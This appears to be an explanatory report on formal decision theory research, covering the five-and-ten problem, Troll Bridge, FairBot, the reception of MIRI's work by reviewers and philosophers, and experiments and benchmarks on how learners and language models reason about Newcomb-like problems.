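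Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. Slepnev's 2012 post gives a concrete example of an agent that fails. The agent chooses between an action that pays 5 and one that pays 10. It receives a proof from another program and, if the proof is valid, takes the action that the proof shows to be best. The other program searches for a proof that the action paying 5 is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one. The agent checks this proof, accepts it, and gets 5. Checking that arguments are valid therefore doesn't protect an agent from whoever chooses which arguments it sees.

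The problem had its name by the end of 2013. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, worked out which agents are vulnerable to it. An agent that takes any action it can prove to be worth at least 7 is safe, because its proof is about the action it takes. But an agent that keeps a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better is vulnerable. If the fallback is the $10, the agent may prove that the fallback is worth $1 and take the $5 instead. The problem arises from comparing an action with one that the agent doesn't take. MIRI couldn't avoid such comparisons by settling for an action that was good enough, because it wanted a way to identify the best one.

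### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein wrote out a version of UDT that reasons by proof and takes the $10. It has a list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each policy in turn, using a halting oracle to determine whether Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent's following the policy implies that outcome. It returns the first policy that has such a proof. If no policy does, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

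In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either move leads to 3, because the copies always move alike. It does find a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to draw a graph or tell the algorithm where its copy is, because the proof establishes how the outcome depends on the algorithm's move.

In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm starts by looking for a proof that some action yields $10. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the $5 bill. It would then also prove that taking the $5 bill yields $10. This proof is spurious like the earlier one, but it overstates the value of the $5 bill instead of understating the value of the $10 bill. The agent would respond by taking the $5 bill, which contradicts the theorem, unless it had already found the proof that taking the $10 bill yields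 $10 and acted on that. So as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, the agent gets $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents he studies, starting every search from the best possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best action.

This protection fails when the algorithm assesses another agent. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the other agent is a program that always outputs Low. The algorithm has to find the best action available to that program. It starts with the payoff 3 and, if Med comes before High on its list, checks whether Med implies that payoff. Peano Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that outputting Med implies a payoff of 3. The algorithm therefore returns Med as the best action, although High has a higher payoff. Nothing contradicts the spurious proof here, because the program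 outputs Low whatever the algorithm returns.

Slepnev warned in 2010 that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would "fail miserably". The failure matters because MIRI's procedure was meant to work for any given agent, including one that chooses badly. Every deterministic program has a fixed output, so anyone who replies that a program fixed to output Low has no other action available must explain which programs do have options. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

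### Three repairs and what they cost

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on UDT with Slepnev, proposed the best-known repair in 2011. The agent first checks whether its theory proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev proved that an agent with this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument works for the two bills. Suppose the theory proved that taking the $10 yields $0. It also proves, from the universe's code, that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. A theory that proves only truths therefore contains no spurious proof about either bill.

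The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that an agent that can edit its own code might delete the rule, and that the rule doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

Forced exploration is a fix for agents that learn from experience. The agent takes each action with some small probability, so it eventually finds out what the $10 pays. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the usual spurious proof about the case it considers 95% likely. Garrabrant found the same fault in agents that choose using logical induction, a market-based method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), he describes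 a trader that bets accurately on what the agent will get from the action it takes, and makes the other action look bad by betting that it would pay little. The bets on the other action are void when the agent doesn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

Exploration occasionally makes those bets count, but an agent that keeps exploring will eventually try something disastrous. It also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as a one-off. The agent would then have evidence that stealing is worthwhile, although a guard with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

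The online post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests a third repair. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself altered to take that action in the present decision, and works out how much the altered copy would get. An altered copy that takes the $10 really does take it, so no premise is false. But the agent may miss its links to other copies. Benson-Tilsen considered evaluating other programs in place of the agent itself, and agreed that this gives correct answers in simple universes. He didn't adopt it, because he wanted to understand agents that recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

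### Agents that pass and still disagree

All of these repairs lead the agent to the $10, but they can lead to opposite choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Slepnev's agent, which uses the chicken rule, cooperates. An agent that considers altered copies of itself defects if the other player's program stays unchanged. An exploring agent also learns to defect if the two players explore independently. When both usually cooperate, a player who defects at random gets 3 instead of 2, and when both usually defect, a player who cooperates at random gets 0 instead of 1, so defecting looks better by 1 in either case. A comment under Slepnev's 2011 post makes the related point that random choice would work as intended only if the copies' randomness were correlated, which isn't very realistic.

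CDT also passes, provided that someone has marked which part of the world is the agent's action. Setting that part to "take the $10" gives a payoff of $10, whatever the agent knows about its own code. The five-and-ten problem can therefore expose a faulty way of constructing counterfactuals, but it can't show whether CDT or UDT is better. The two theories agree here because nothing else in the world depends on how the agent decides, and in such cases they have the same notion of what would happen.

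A sceptic could conclude that the test is too easy to be of much interest. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the failure entirely to using the logical "if" instead of the counterfactual "if". On this view, the bug is quite specific and other formal systems can avoid it fairly easily. This is right about the proof-based agents, but it doesn't settle what the counterfactual "if" should mean for a program whose output is already fixed.

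Demski and Garrabrant value the five-and-ten problem because it shows confusion about choice even when the agent knows everything relevant and only has to pick the larger sum. They agree that the danger isn't a future machine that can't choose between two banknotes. People find the choice easy. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking it would leave her with less. Whoever poses the problem also finds it easy, because they can imagine putting different agents into the same situation and comparing the results. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work is in dividing the world into an agent and a setting where other agents could take its place, and an agent inside the world has to do this for itself.

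### A bridge that the agent won't cross

Troll Bridge is a harder case, aimed at agents that already take the $10. Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay on its own side for 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In the version for agents with probabilistic beliefs, the agent gives probability 0 to anything its theory disproves. It follows a form of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if the payoffs tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

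1. Suppose the agent's theory proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it isn't crossing for the payoff. It must be following the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. The theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10.

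The agent stays where it is because it is certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It would stay even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001, because it isn't weighing a small risk that its logic is faulty against the gain of 10. Yet if its theory is sound, the chicken rule never applies, and an agent that crossed for the payoff would have been safe.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A troll that punishes exploration can also deter agents that learn by trial and error without reasoning logically, but these agents keep crossing if they start out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

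The verdict on Troll Bridge is less secure than the verdict on the two bills. One commenter thought that an agent that acts only on proofs is right not to cross, because to cross it would have to prove its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can do that. Demski accepts that such an agent can't prove the bridge safe, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. He compares the problem to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Otherwise she might reason in a circle, avoiding a move because it looks insane when it only looks that way because she avoids it.

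One could also call the problem unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the payoff depends on why the agent crosses as well as whether it does. When another commenter observed that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to match. Doing so preserves the argument, but it makes the troll seem more designed to punish a particular kind of agent.

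Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because proof-based agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the chicken rule exposes them to Troll Bridge. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard. He came to prefer counterfactuals that an agent doesn't calculate from its conditional expectations, and these might avoid the problem. An agent could then still expect 10 from crossing, even while supposing that its theory proves otherwise, so the argument would fail at step 2.

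More recent research has moved away from agents that must prove their actions good before taking them. In 2025, Demski and two colleagues turned to expected utility instead, citing the obstacles that Löb's theorem had created for such agents. Stuart Armstrong had already noted that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But an agent that maximises expected utility still fails the Troll Bridge problem by refusing to cross if it treats every proof it finds as certain.

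## How did philosophers and AI researchers receive the work?

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research came from a funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2016, while deciding how much to give MIRI, it asked computer scientists to review some of MIRI's recent results. None of those results was about decision theory. Nobody organised a similar review among philosophers, so the evidence of their views is scattered across a published referee report, an article in a leading journal, a few essays and interviews, and a long online argument.

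### What the computer scientists read

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. These preferences may partly explain why decision theory was missing, since Soares and Fallenstein had written their main reports on it in 2014.

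The outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, covered four of the five results between them, as did the advisers. The fifth was the then unpublished work on logical induction, MIRI's best answer to what counts as good reasoning about unproved mathematics. MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it.

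Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the question forms for the outside reviewers and for the advisers. The reviewers had to judge how new and how sound a paper was, how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results (for example, whether a graduate student could do it in a month), and how much it revealed about good reasoning when one can't work out every consequence of what one knows. The advisers had to identify the obstacle to safe AI that a paper addressed, say whether the obstacle was real, and compare the work with other approaches to safety.

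In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) published forecasts he had made before the reviews came in. For each paper, he estimated how likely an outside reviewer was to find it good, middling or bad.

| Subject of the paper | Forecast (good / middling / bad) | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own logic | 10% / 65% / 25% | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once |
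| Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical relations between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | One did not find the results interesting, and the other was not very impressed |
| Predicting computations whose results arrive late | 8% / 57% / 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought a competent student could derive the main results in a day or two |
| "Optimal predictors", an unfinished draft | 25% / 35% / 40% | Opinions were very mixed |

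Soares predicted the general reaction roughly correctly, but he gave the theorem prover only a 10% chance of a good review, and it got the most favorable one. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the work on late results incorrect. After the review, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems on the 2014 agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. It considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, though it noted that it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality hard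 to evaluate. The grants are a poor guide to what anyone thought of the research, since the first was partly a reward for drawing early attention to the alignment problem and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

Decision theory came up only briefly. One adviser, reviewing the paper on late results, thought progress on counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. Soares replied that a good account of counterfactuals would first need a theory of logical uncertainty, because an agent comparing its options has to assign probabilities to outputs its algorithm can't produce.

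He also explained why he cared about both problems. One can think of AI as the search for an action that maximizes a function, which measures how good the world would be if the system took that action. Logical uncertainty matters for carrying out the search, and decision theory matters "so we can pick the right version" of the function. Neither form included a question about whether MIRI had any way to tell which version was right.

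### Dewey's two verdicts

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment in 2017. It covered "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the group of problems that includes decision theory and logical uncertainty. He thought there was about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research. He lowered the figure to about 10% because he thought other approaches were more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. Both figures are for the whole programme, not decision theory alone.

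His doubt came partly from how few AI researchers had come to advocate the programme. He considered whether MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style had put them off. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised one of them, which suggests they weren't simply dismissive. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction. This is decent evidence that their lack of interest in the programme reflected a judgement about the research.

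Dewey came to the opposite conclusion about philosophers. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI had taken philosophical decision theory a very significant step forward. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, partly on the absence of good objections, and a little on his own reading. He would have expected such promising work to have more advocates among professional philosophers, and he attributed the shortage to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for the wider programme, because he had no comparable expert testimony in its favour.

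The two verdicts are consistent, but there was little evidence for the second. Dewey doesn't say who the philosophers were. He also wrote before Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections, so it would be harder now to claim that there are no good ones.

### A rejection and an acceptance

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, as he recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He advised the editors to invite a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and Schwarz thinks a few more rounds of major revisions could probably have made this one publishable.

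He didn't count his disagreement against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. By his standards, a paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the FDT paper met only the first of these standards.

Schwarz complained that the paper wavers between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and asking what would happen if FDT recommended it. Several defenders of CDT also ask the first question, so using it would make FDT a special case of CDT, and Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to keep only the second. He also complained that they didn't mention two similar theories, one by Gauthier and the other Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

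MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most respected journals in the field, had accepted another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares, which appeared in 2020. Acceptance shows that the journal's editors thought the argument deserved philosophers' attention, not that they agreed with it. Levinstein himself apparently doesn't hold the theory. When Bentham's Bulldog renewed the dispute in June 2026, he first wrote that one academic decision theorist adopts FDT, meaning Levinstein. He then corrected himself, saying that Levinstein does not, and that he thinks the number is "literally zero".

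This is one blogger's impression, and the PhilPapers surveys can't be used to check it because they covered Newcomb's problem but not FDT. A LessWrong commenter replied with another impression, that the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work at AI companies and other organisations outside universities, and that many of them accept some form of FDT. If both are right, FDT has support among philosophers, but not among academic specialists in decision theory.

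### Why did so few philosophers take it up?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who then directed Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018) that nobody had written up the new theories as rigorously as CDT and EDT. So she couldn't tell whether they offered a real competitor or only "some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

She mentioned functional, timeless and updateless decision theory, names that could confuse an outsider. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010, a year after Dai proposed updateless decision theory. The newer theories superseded timeless decision theory because it refuses to pay after losing a bet like the one on a fair coin. "Functional decision theory" was introduced in 2017 as an umbrella term for approaches like updateless decision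 theory. A philosopher who wanted to assess the theory would first have had to find out which version its supporters still held.

In 2019 someone quoted Greaves's remark to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, and asked why academic experts seemed sceptical. Shlegeris said he wasn't sure. He had read Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticisms, thought he understood them, and found them unpersuasive. He also thought the critics had missed some of the arguments for FDT, though he admitted that disagreeing with the most obvious experts is always awkward. But he guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing literature were "completely legitimate".

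Bensinger agreed that the FDT paper was poorly situated in the literature, and said this was because AI researchers had written it. He saw it as part of the "success-first" tradition of Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Greene. He added that MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked. FDT's critics may also have neglected relevant literature. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay noted that neither he nor MacAskill discusses the philosophical work on when two different physical systems carry out the same computation, which bears directly on their objection about the two calculators.

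Critics and defenders agree about the missing literature, so that explanation is well supported. But it accounts for the trouble with the referee better than the lack of converts, since Schwarz still rejected the theory after reconstructing it in a form he considered clearer.

Garfinkel and Christiano's explanation, that philosophers were asking a different question, may account for more of the indifference. A philosopher who studies which acts are rational has little professional reason to follow a debate about which agents to build. But the explanation fits Schwarz and MacAskill less well, because both considered the design question and still criticized FDT.

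Shlegeris suspected that he and decision theorists have different intuitions. He borrowed a distinction that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had drawn in discussing quantum mechanics, between people who think the equations are what is real and people who think tables and chairs are. Shlegeris guessed that most decision theorists belong to the second group, so they are less interested in writing down a theory that would have good results if an agent used it, and don't share his sense that this question is simple and fundamental. Bensinger thought decision theorists were making mistakes. In his view, everyday ideas of control and choice are confused, and thinking about copies and predictors exposes the confusion. He thought philosophers who feel that rationality forces them into a worse result could avoid that result by finding the flaw in their reasoning.

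Bentham's Bulldog instead takes the disagreement as evidence against FDT. He grants that something like FDT appeals to many people when they first hear of these problems, including students new to philosophy. He thinks that if nearly all the experts reject it after long study, the most likely reason is that it doesn't survive scrutiny. This argument has some weight, but it depends on most decision theorists having studied FDT at length, and there is little published evidence that they have.

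MIRI's distance from universities may also have affected how its work was received. Soares said that such problems are often an awkward fit for academia, which is part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. Schwarz denies that the journal rejected the FDT paper because its authors were outsiders, and the success of *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests that journals were open to the subject. The distance could still have hurt the FDT paper indirectly, since a specialist would have been more likely to know that it needed to mention Gauthier and Fisher.

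### Which complaints would a criterion have answered?

One complaint in the reviews is about the choice of success criterion. The paper on probabilities for mathematical claims defined a standard called uniform coherence and gave an algorithm that meets it. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy asked why the properties in the definition were the "right" ones. For instance, the standard covers sequences of claims in which each implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason why real decision-makers should care about such sequences. MIRI had a criterion in this case but hadn't persuaded the reviewer to accept it. Logical induction later gave a better answer, because its criterion led to many properties that people already wanted.

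The same reviewer objected that the algorithm was far too slow because its running time grows doubly exponentially. Soares replied that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. The reviewer wanted something that would help a decision-maker with limited time, while Soares wanted a better ideal. They could have avoided this disagreement by first agreeing on what the algorithm was for.

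Schwarz's question about how Yudkowsky and Soares measured performance is of the same kind, and an agreed criterion would have supplied the measure. It would have addressed Greaves's complaint less directly, because a theory must be stated exactly before anyone can test it. Applying a criterion would have exposed the gaps in FDT without filling them.

Other complaints, such as gaps in a proof and missing references, had nothing to do with a success criterion and could be fixed in the usual ways. A criterion also wouldn't have removed Dewey's main worry, because a decision theory could have met every condition MIRI set for it and still been no help with real systems. Dewey knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. He cited AIXI, which has an exact definition but doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Soares answered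 that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field was already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave better examples of useful basic theory.

Bensinger's defence implies that MIRI did have a criterion for decision theory, which was success. He thinks MIRI's work made that criterion more credible. Before UDT, neither CDT nor EDT clearly outperformed the other, so it was harder to argue that philosophers should judge theories by results. But Schwarz doesn't accept average success as an adequate test.

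## Could an outsider make progress that others would recognise?

Experts have argued over Newcomb's problem since 1969, and there is no agreed test for an answer. A newcomer could take this as a reason to stay away or to try.

An outsider has reason to stay away because she couldn't prove herself right. An unknown mathematician with a better algorithm for logical induction could publish a proof that it meets the criterion, and her reputation wouldn't matter. Someone with a new theory of counterfactuals has no criterion to meet, so she may not be able to tell whether she has solved the problem or restated it. For example, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) translates CDT, EDT and FDT into operations on causal graphs, with extra variables for the mechanisms behind each decision. This makes the theories easier to compare, but somebody still has to draw the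 graph, and there is no test for whether the translation has brought anyone closer to identifying the best action. Her success would depend on the judgement of a few insiders, and MIRI's researchers and academic decision theorists disagree about what good work looks like.

The same facts also give an outsider reasons to try. The field has no settled theory, so nobody can reject a new idea merely for contradicting one, and the work needs no laboratory. MIRI also chose its 2014 topics partly because they were "uncrowded". Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial for reliable software, mainly because many people were already working on it. When each side thinks the other has made an elementary mistake, a fresh reader might notice something both have missed.

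If the first argument is right, outsiders should have persuaded only people who already shared their judgements. If the second is right, people on both sides should have responded to some of the outsiders' results.

### From forum posts to MIRI's agenda

UDT came from outside MIRI's staff. Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, posted the idea on LessWrong, and Slepnev, another programmer, posted designs for agents that choose by searching for proofs. Neither needed a university job or a philosophy degree to do this, and within five years of Dai's post, MIRI was building its agenda on their work.

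Slepnev described his agents as short programs and proved what they would do, so even someone who disliked the approach could check the proofs. Readers found flaws, including the spurious proofs behind the five-and-ten problem.

Dai's proposal was harder to check. It won support because it gave attractive answers to many puzzles at once, so people who didn't find those answers attractive had less reason to accept it. Most of its early supporters read a forum where Yudkowsky had already argued for taking one box. Nine years later, Greaves still couldn't tell whether the theories in this family were real competitors to CDT and EDT. UDT gives some support to both arguments, since an outsider changed MIRI's research but had much less effect on people who judged the puzzles differently.

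### Programs that read each other's code

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein of MIRI, published a result about a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. They wanted a program that cooperates with programs like itself and is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. They didn't ask which move is rational.

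One easy design cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can't be exploited, but it is fragile, because renaming one variable in the opponent's code is enough to make the program defect. Bárász and colleagues studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two FairBots, A and B, play each other.

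1. Suppose there is a proof that A and B both cooperate.
2. Each then has a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
3. So if it is provable that both cooperate, they do. Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves that both cooperate, so they do.

Löb's theorem produces cooperation here, whereas it leads a badly designed agent to take $5 instead of $10. A and B need not have identical code, so different people could have written them. FairBot cannot be exploited, provided Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. This result requires unlimited time to search for proofs, but a later theorem by Critch extends it to programs with limited resources.

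A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The theorem describes what certain programs do, not what would have happened if one of them had done something else. She might even submit a FairBot herself, because the opponent reads her program, so her choice of program causally affects its move.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't answer MIRI's original question. FairBot isn't always the best program to submit. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2, although defecting would get 3. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects against such an opponent and still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But no program does best against every opponent. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional defector, so a program would have to be exploitable to get it to cooperate. Choosing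 the best program requires assumptions about which opponents it will meet, and the theorem doesn't supply them.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Caspar Oesterheld and his doctoral adviser, Vincent Conitzer, worked on the dispute at a university. A defender of CDT can say that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are poorer because they had worse opportunities. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case where a follower of CDT gives money away despite being free to keep it.

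In their case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 with probability 0.25, so his expected result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining costs nothing, so EDT recommends it, as do other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. CDT starts from the buyer's beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, respectively, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither.

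Probability of money in box 1 = p₀ + p₂

Probability of money in box 2 = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums total 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, so he buys. Once he has paid, he takes his own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

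Oesterheld and Conitzer add one more step that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and he knows he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

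The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.03 in each box instead of $3. CDT values the better-looking box at 0.5 × $2.03 − $1 or more, a gain of at least 1.5 cents, but the buyer's average result is 0.49 × $2.03 − $1, a loss of about half a cent. People are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program is completely predictable if the seller can read its code, and MIRI was worried about this kind of agent.

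The buyer could try to protect himself by tossing a coin, but CDT never prefers this to buying the box that looks better. If the seller can see him toss the coin, she can also empty both boxes when he does, and CDT then advises against tossing it.

Schwarz, a defender of CDT, replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that he "can't see any appeal" in the idea that buying a box is right, but he denies that CDT recommends it. In the version of CDT he prefers, a choice must have the highest expected utility by the beliefs the agent has when making it. A buyer who is about to take box 1 has evidence that it is empty, so he can't rationally take it. But he can't rationally decline either, because if he is sure he will decline, both boxes probably contain $3. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes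 a profit on average and does better than followers of EDT.

If she can predict it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, though he can understand the view that no option is then permitted or forbidden. He accepts that it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT allowed choices that together guarantee a loss.

This exchange is good evidence that outsiders should try. Neither Oesterheld nor Conitzer worked for MIRI, and Conitzer's field is computer science, yet a leading journal, The Philosophical Quarterly, published their argument and a prominent defender of CDT took it seriously. Both sides dislike the sure loss and now dispute which version of CDT avoids it. Publishing in a journal may have helped. According to Oesterheld, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario online, but Schwarz answered the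 journal article.

The result does more to answer MIRI's question than the FairBot theorem does, because it gives a reason to reject some ways of constructing hypothetical cases. It doesn't show which of the remaining ways is correct, and an agent could decline the boxes and still choose badly elsewhere.

### What agents learn from rewards

In 2021 Oesterheld also published a paper on reinforcement learning with James Bell and two other colleagues. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Bell and colleagues studied what such a learner ends up doing when its rewards depend on its policy as well as on its actions. They proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action can only settle on a policy they call "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best given that the environment is responding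 to that policy.

Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and takes only box B with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the learner will act on a given occasion, so it fills box B with probability p. The average rewards are:

Box B alone: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more at every value of p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns $1,000 each time. Always taking one box would earn $1,000,000 each time, but the learner can't settle on that policy because it gets $1,000 more whenever it experiments with taking both. Bell and colleagues also found Newcomb-like environments where such learners don't settle on any policy.

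Both a defender and a critic of CDT can accept the theorem, but the defender could say that the learner has found the right answer, and the critic that its training has left it poor. The theorem matters to engineers because they train many AI systems with rewards.

A 2026 experiment produced a similar effect in a language model. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the grades are:

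Cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Defecting scores about 1.13 more than cooperating, however the 16 answers split between the two. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each answer would get 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision problems, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. The experimenters had designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they thought it very unlikely that companies would train models in environments so similar to theirs. One reader who favours FDT thought that FDT probably also recommends defecting in this set-up.

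In 2023, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published a theory of bounded inductive rationality, which also concerns repeated choices. Demski worked at MIRI, and the other two came from academia. Like Bell and colleagues, they got exact results by leaving out single decisions, and they did not settle the original dispute.

### Questions with an answer key

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset that tests how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, comes from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, which a second expert checked. One might ask what CDT would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box or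 two.

Epoch AI scores only the 407 questions that have objectively correct answers, which excludes the attitude questions. A model that guesses at random gets 40%. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that each answer to an attitude question is tagged as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model understands the theories without anyone first having to decide which theory is right.

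People also dispute what some decision theories recommend, so even the correct answers in the dataset depend on careful selection of cases. The dataset has very few cases like the smoking lesion, because many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends refraining from smoking. Members of the team explain this in comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online review of an Anthropic model.

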